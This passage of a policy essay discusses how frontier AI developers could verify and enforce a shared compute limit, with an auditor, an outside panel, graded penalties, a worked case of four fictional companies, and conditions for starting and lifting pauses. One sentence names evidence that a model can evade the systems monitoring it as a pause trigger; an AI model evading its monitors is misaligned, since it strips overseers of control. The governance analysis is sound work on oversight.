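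The disputed work should therefore stop as soon as the auditor queries it. More than half of all alarms would be false in the example above, so this interim stop should cover only the jobs the auditor queried. An honest developer would then lose a few weeks on one project.

### Who decides, and what they can do

Rivals should not judge whether a developer has cheated, because a guilty verdict could hold back their competitor or free them from their own limits. Developers can't reliably judge themselves either. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the previous two years, with no external standard to stop it.

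The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives the decision to an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. That reflects who has the power to enforce a treaty, but the council could deadlock if either country accused the other. Companies could instead have the auditor establish the facts. A panel of five outsiders with no financial stake in any participant would then decide by majority vote within a week. If the panel missed its deadline, the interim stop would continue, so an accused developer would gain nothing by delaying.

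| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Late report, with logs intact | The auditor records it, and a second one within six months brings a site visit |
| Figure outside the tolerance | The developer has five days to explain and stops the disputed work |
| Excess caused by an honest mistake | The developer later gives up twice the compute it gained |
| Hidden excess, or refusal to give access | The auditor tells every participant the same day, and a longer penalty follows |
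| Large hidden training run | The limits lapse for everyone until a fixed review date |

The last response would mean racing again, so it should require the strongest evidence. Companies would also need legal protection before agreeing to respond together.

### Six months with four developers

Suppose four developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, agree in January to keep their training compute at its starting level, which they call 100. The measurement has a standard deviation of 3, and an auditor queries any measurement above 106.

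January's reports are due on February 10. Birch's arrives on February 17 because of a fault in its accounting software. The auditor compares the report with the fingerprints that Birch's computers sent each day, finds that they match, and records the delay.

On March 10, the auditor measures Cedar's compute for February at 112, which is four standard deviations above the limit, so random error is unlikely. Cedar says it knows of no extra training. On March 12, it stops the jobs that seem to account for the rise and hands over their checkpoints. The other three developers learn that an inquiry is open and keep to their limits.

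On April 2 the auditor reports that four of the 12 extra points came from its own software, which had overcounted operations with 8-bit numbers. The other eight came from a team that ran reinforcement learning on an existing product and thought product updates did not count. Server logs and separate interviews support this account. On April 9 the panel finds a breach but no concealment. Cedar gained eight points in February and about three in early March, so it must give up twice the total, 22 points, in May.

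Cedar trains at 78 in May. On 10 June the auditor measures 79, which is within the tolerance, and the panel closes the case.

If retaliation had been automatic, all four companies would have been racing since 10 March because of a counting error and a misunderstanding. But if Cedar had really been hiding a 90-day run that began on 1 February, the run would have been 43% complete when the work stopped and 74% complete when the panel decided. A three-month inquiry without an interim stop would have let Cedar finish it.

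### What triggers a pause and what lifts it

A dangerous model calls for a faster response than a suspicious compute figure. Alaga and Schuett wanted a high threshold for a failed test, because a pause is so disruptive, but also wanted to avoid missing a dangerous model, and they didn't settle how to balance the two. One solution is to pause in two stages. The developer whose model fails would pause immediately, and the others would follow within a week if a different test confirmed the result. The trigger could be an agreed capability score, or evidence that a model can evade the systems that monitor it. Alaga and Schuett also pass on advice that companies should plan other uses for idle chips and avoid promising release dates.

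Arms-control treaties offer little guidance on ending a pause. Finke (2026) surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and found none that named specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. A good condition for ending a pause would track the real danger, but one that everyone can check may not. Companies would also try to satisfy the condition's wording without making their models safer.

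Finke recommends slowing down for a fixed period, after which an organisation created at the start sets the conditions for continuing development. This gives experts time to learn what safety requires, but participants would have to sign without knowing the conditions. The arrangement would suit governments better than companies, which could start with renewable six-month terms instead. Developers who expect the limits to end on a known date can also prepare to race afterwards. Raising the limits in small steps, with new tests after each one, would give them less reason to do so.

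The condition for ending a pause can be more specific when the pause follows a failed test. The auditor would have to confirm the developer's fix with tests the developer had not seen. If nobody could fix the model, the pause would continue until the panel's next scheduled review.

Finke would also let countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. A company that already has its chips could resume racing much sooner, so it should keep reporting and stay within its limits throughout the notice period.

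### Outsiders, newcomers and better methods

A leading developer that refuses to join would limit how long the others could slow down, just as Chinese competition limits how long American companies could. According to the draft treaty's estimates, an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before another country caught up. The treaty would offer member countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and would use sanctions where necessary. Companies have no comparable powers. They could agree to review their limits when an outsider's released models came within a set distance of their own in capability, though the outsider's internal models might already be closer.

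A new company needs an absolute limit, because a limit set as a percentage of its tiny starting level would prevent it from growing. It could join when it first plans a training run above 10^25 FLOP. Chips that it rents or receives from an existing participant should count towards that participant's limit. Otherwise, a developer could avoid its limit by creating a new company.

A developer can also make a big advance without breaking any rule. Suppose Dogwood finds a method that achieves the same results with a fifth less compute. Its training compute stays at 100, but its next model improves as much as if Dogwood had used 125. The auditor could test the method on a small model in a secure room to check that the improvement comes from the method and not from hidden compute.

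Because of advances like this, Scher thinks a lasting halt has to cover algorithms and data as well as compute. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 LessWrong post, proposes limits under which a well-resourced team would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. If a more efficient method leaked, the authority might order developers to destroy their newest models and return to earlier ones. The prospect of such an order would give developers a strong reason to hide their discoveries.

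A milder rule would lower Dogwood's limit to 80 and leave the others at 100 until they adopted the method. Dogwood could still train equally good models and would save a fifth of the cost, so it would have some reason to report the discovery. It would also have to wait before using any unexpectedly strong model in research, but the panel would not treat the advance as a violation.
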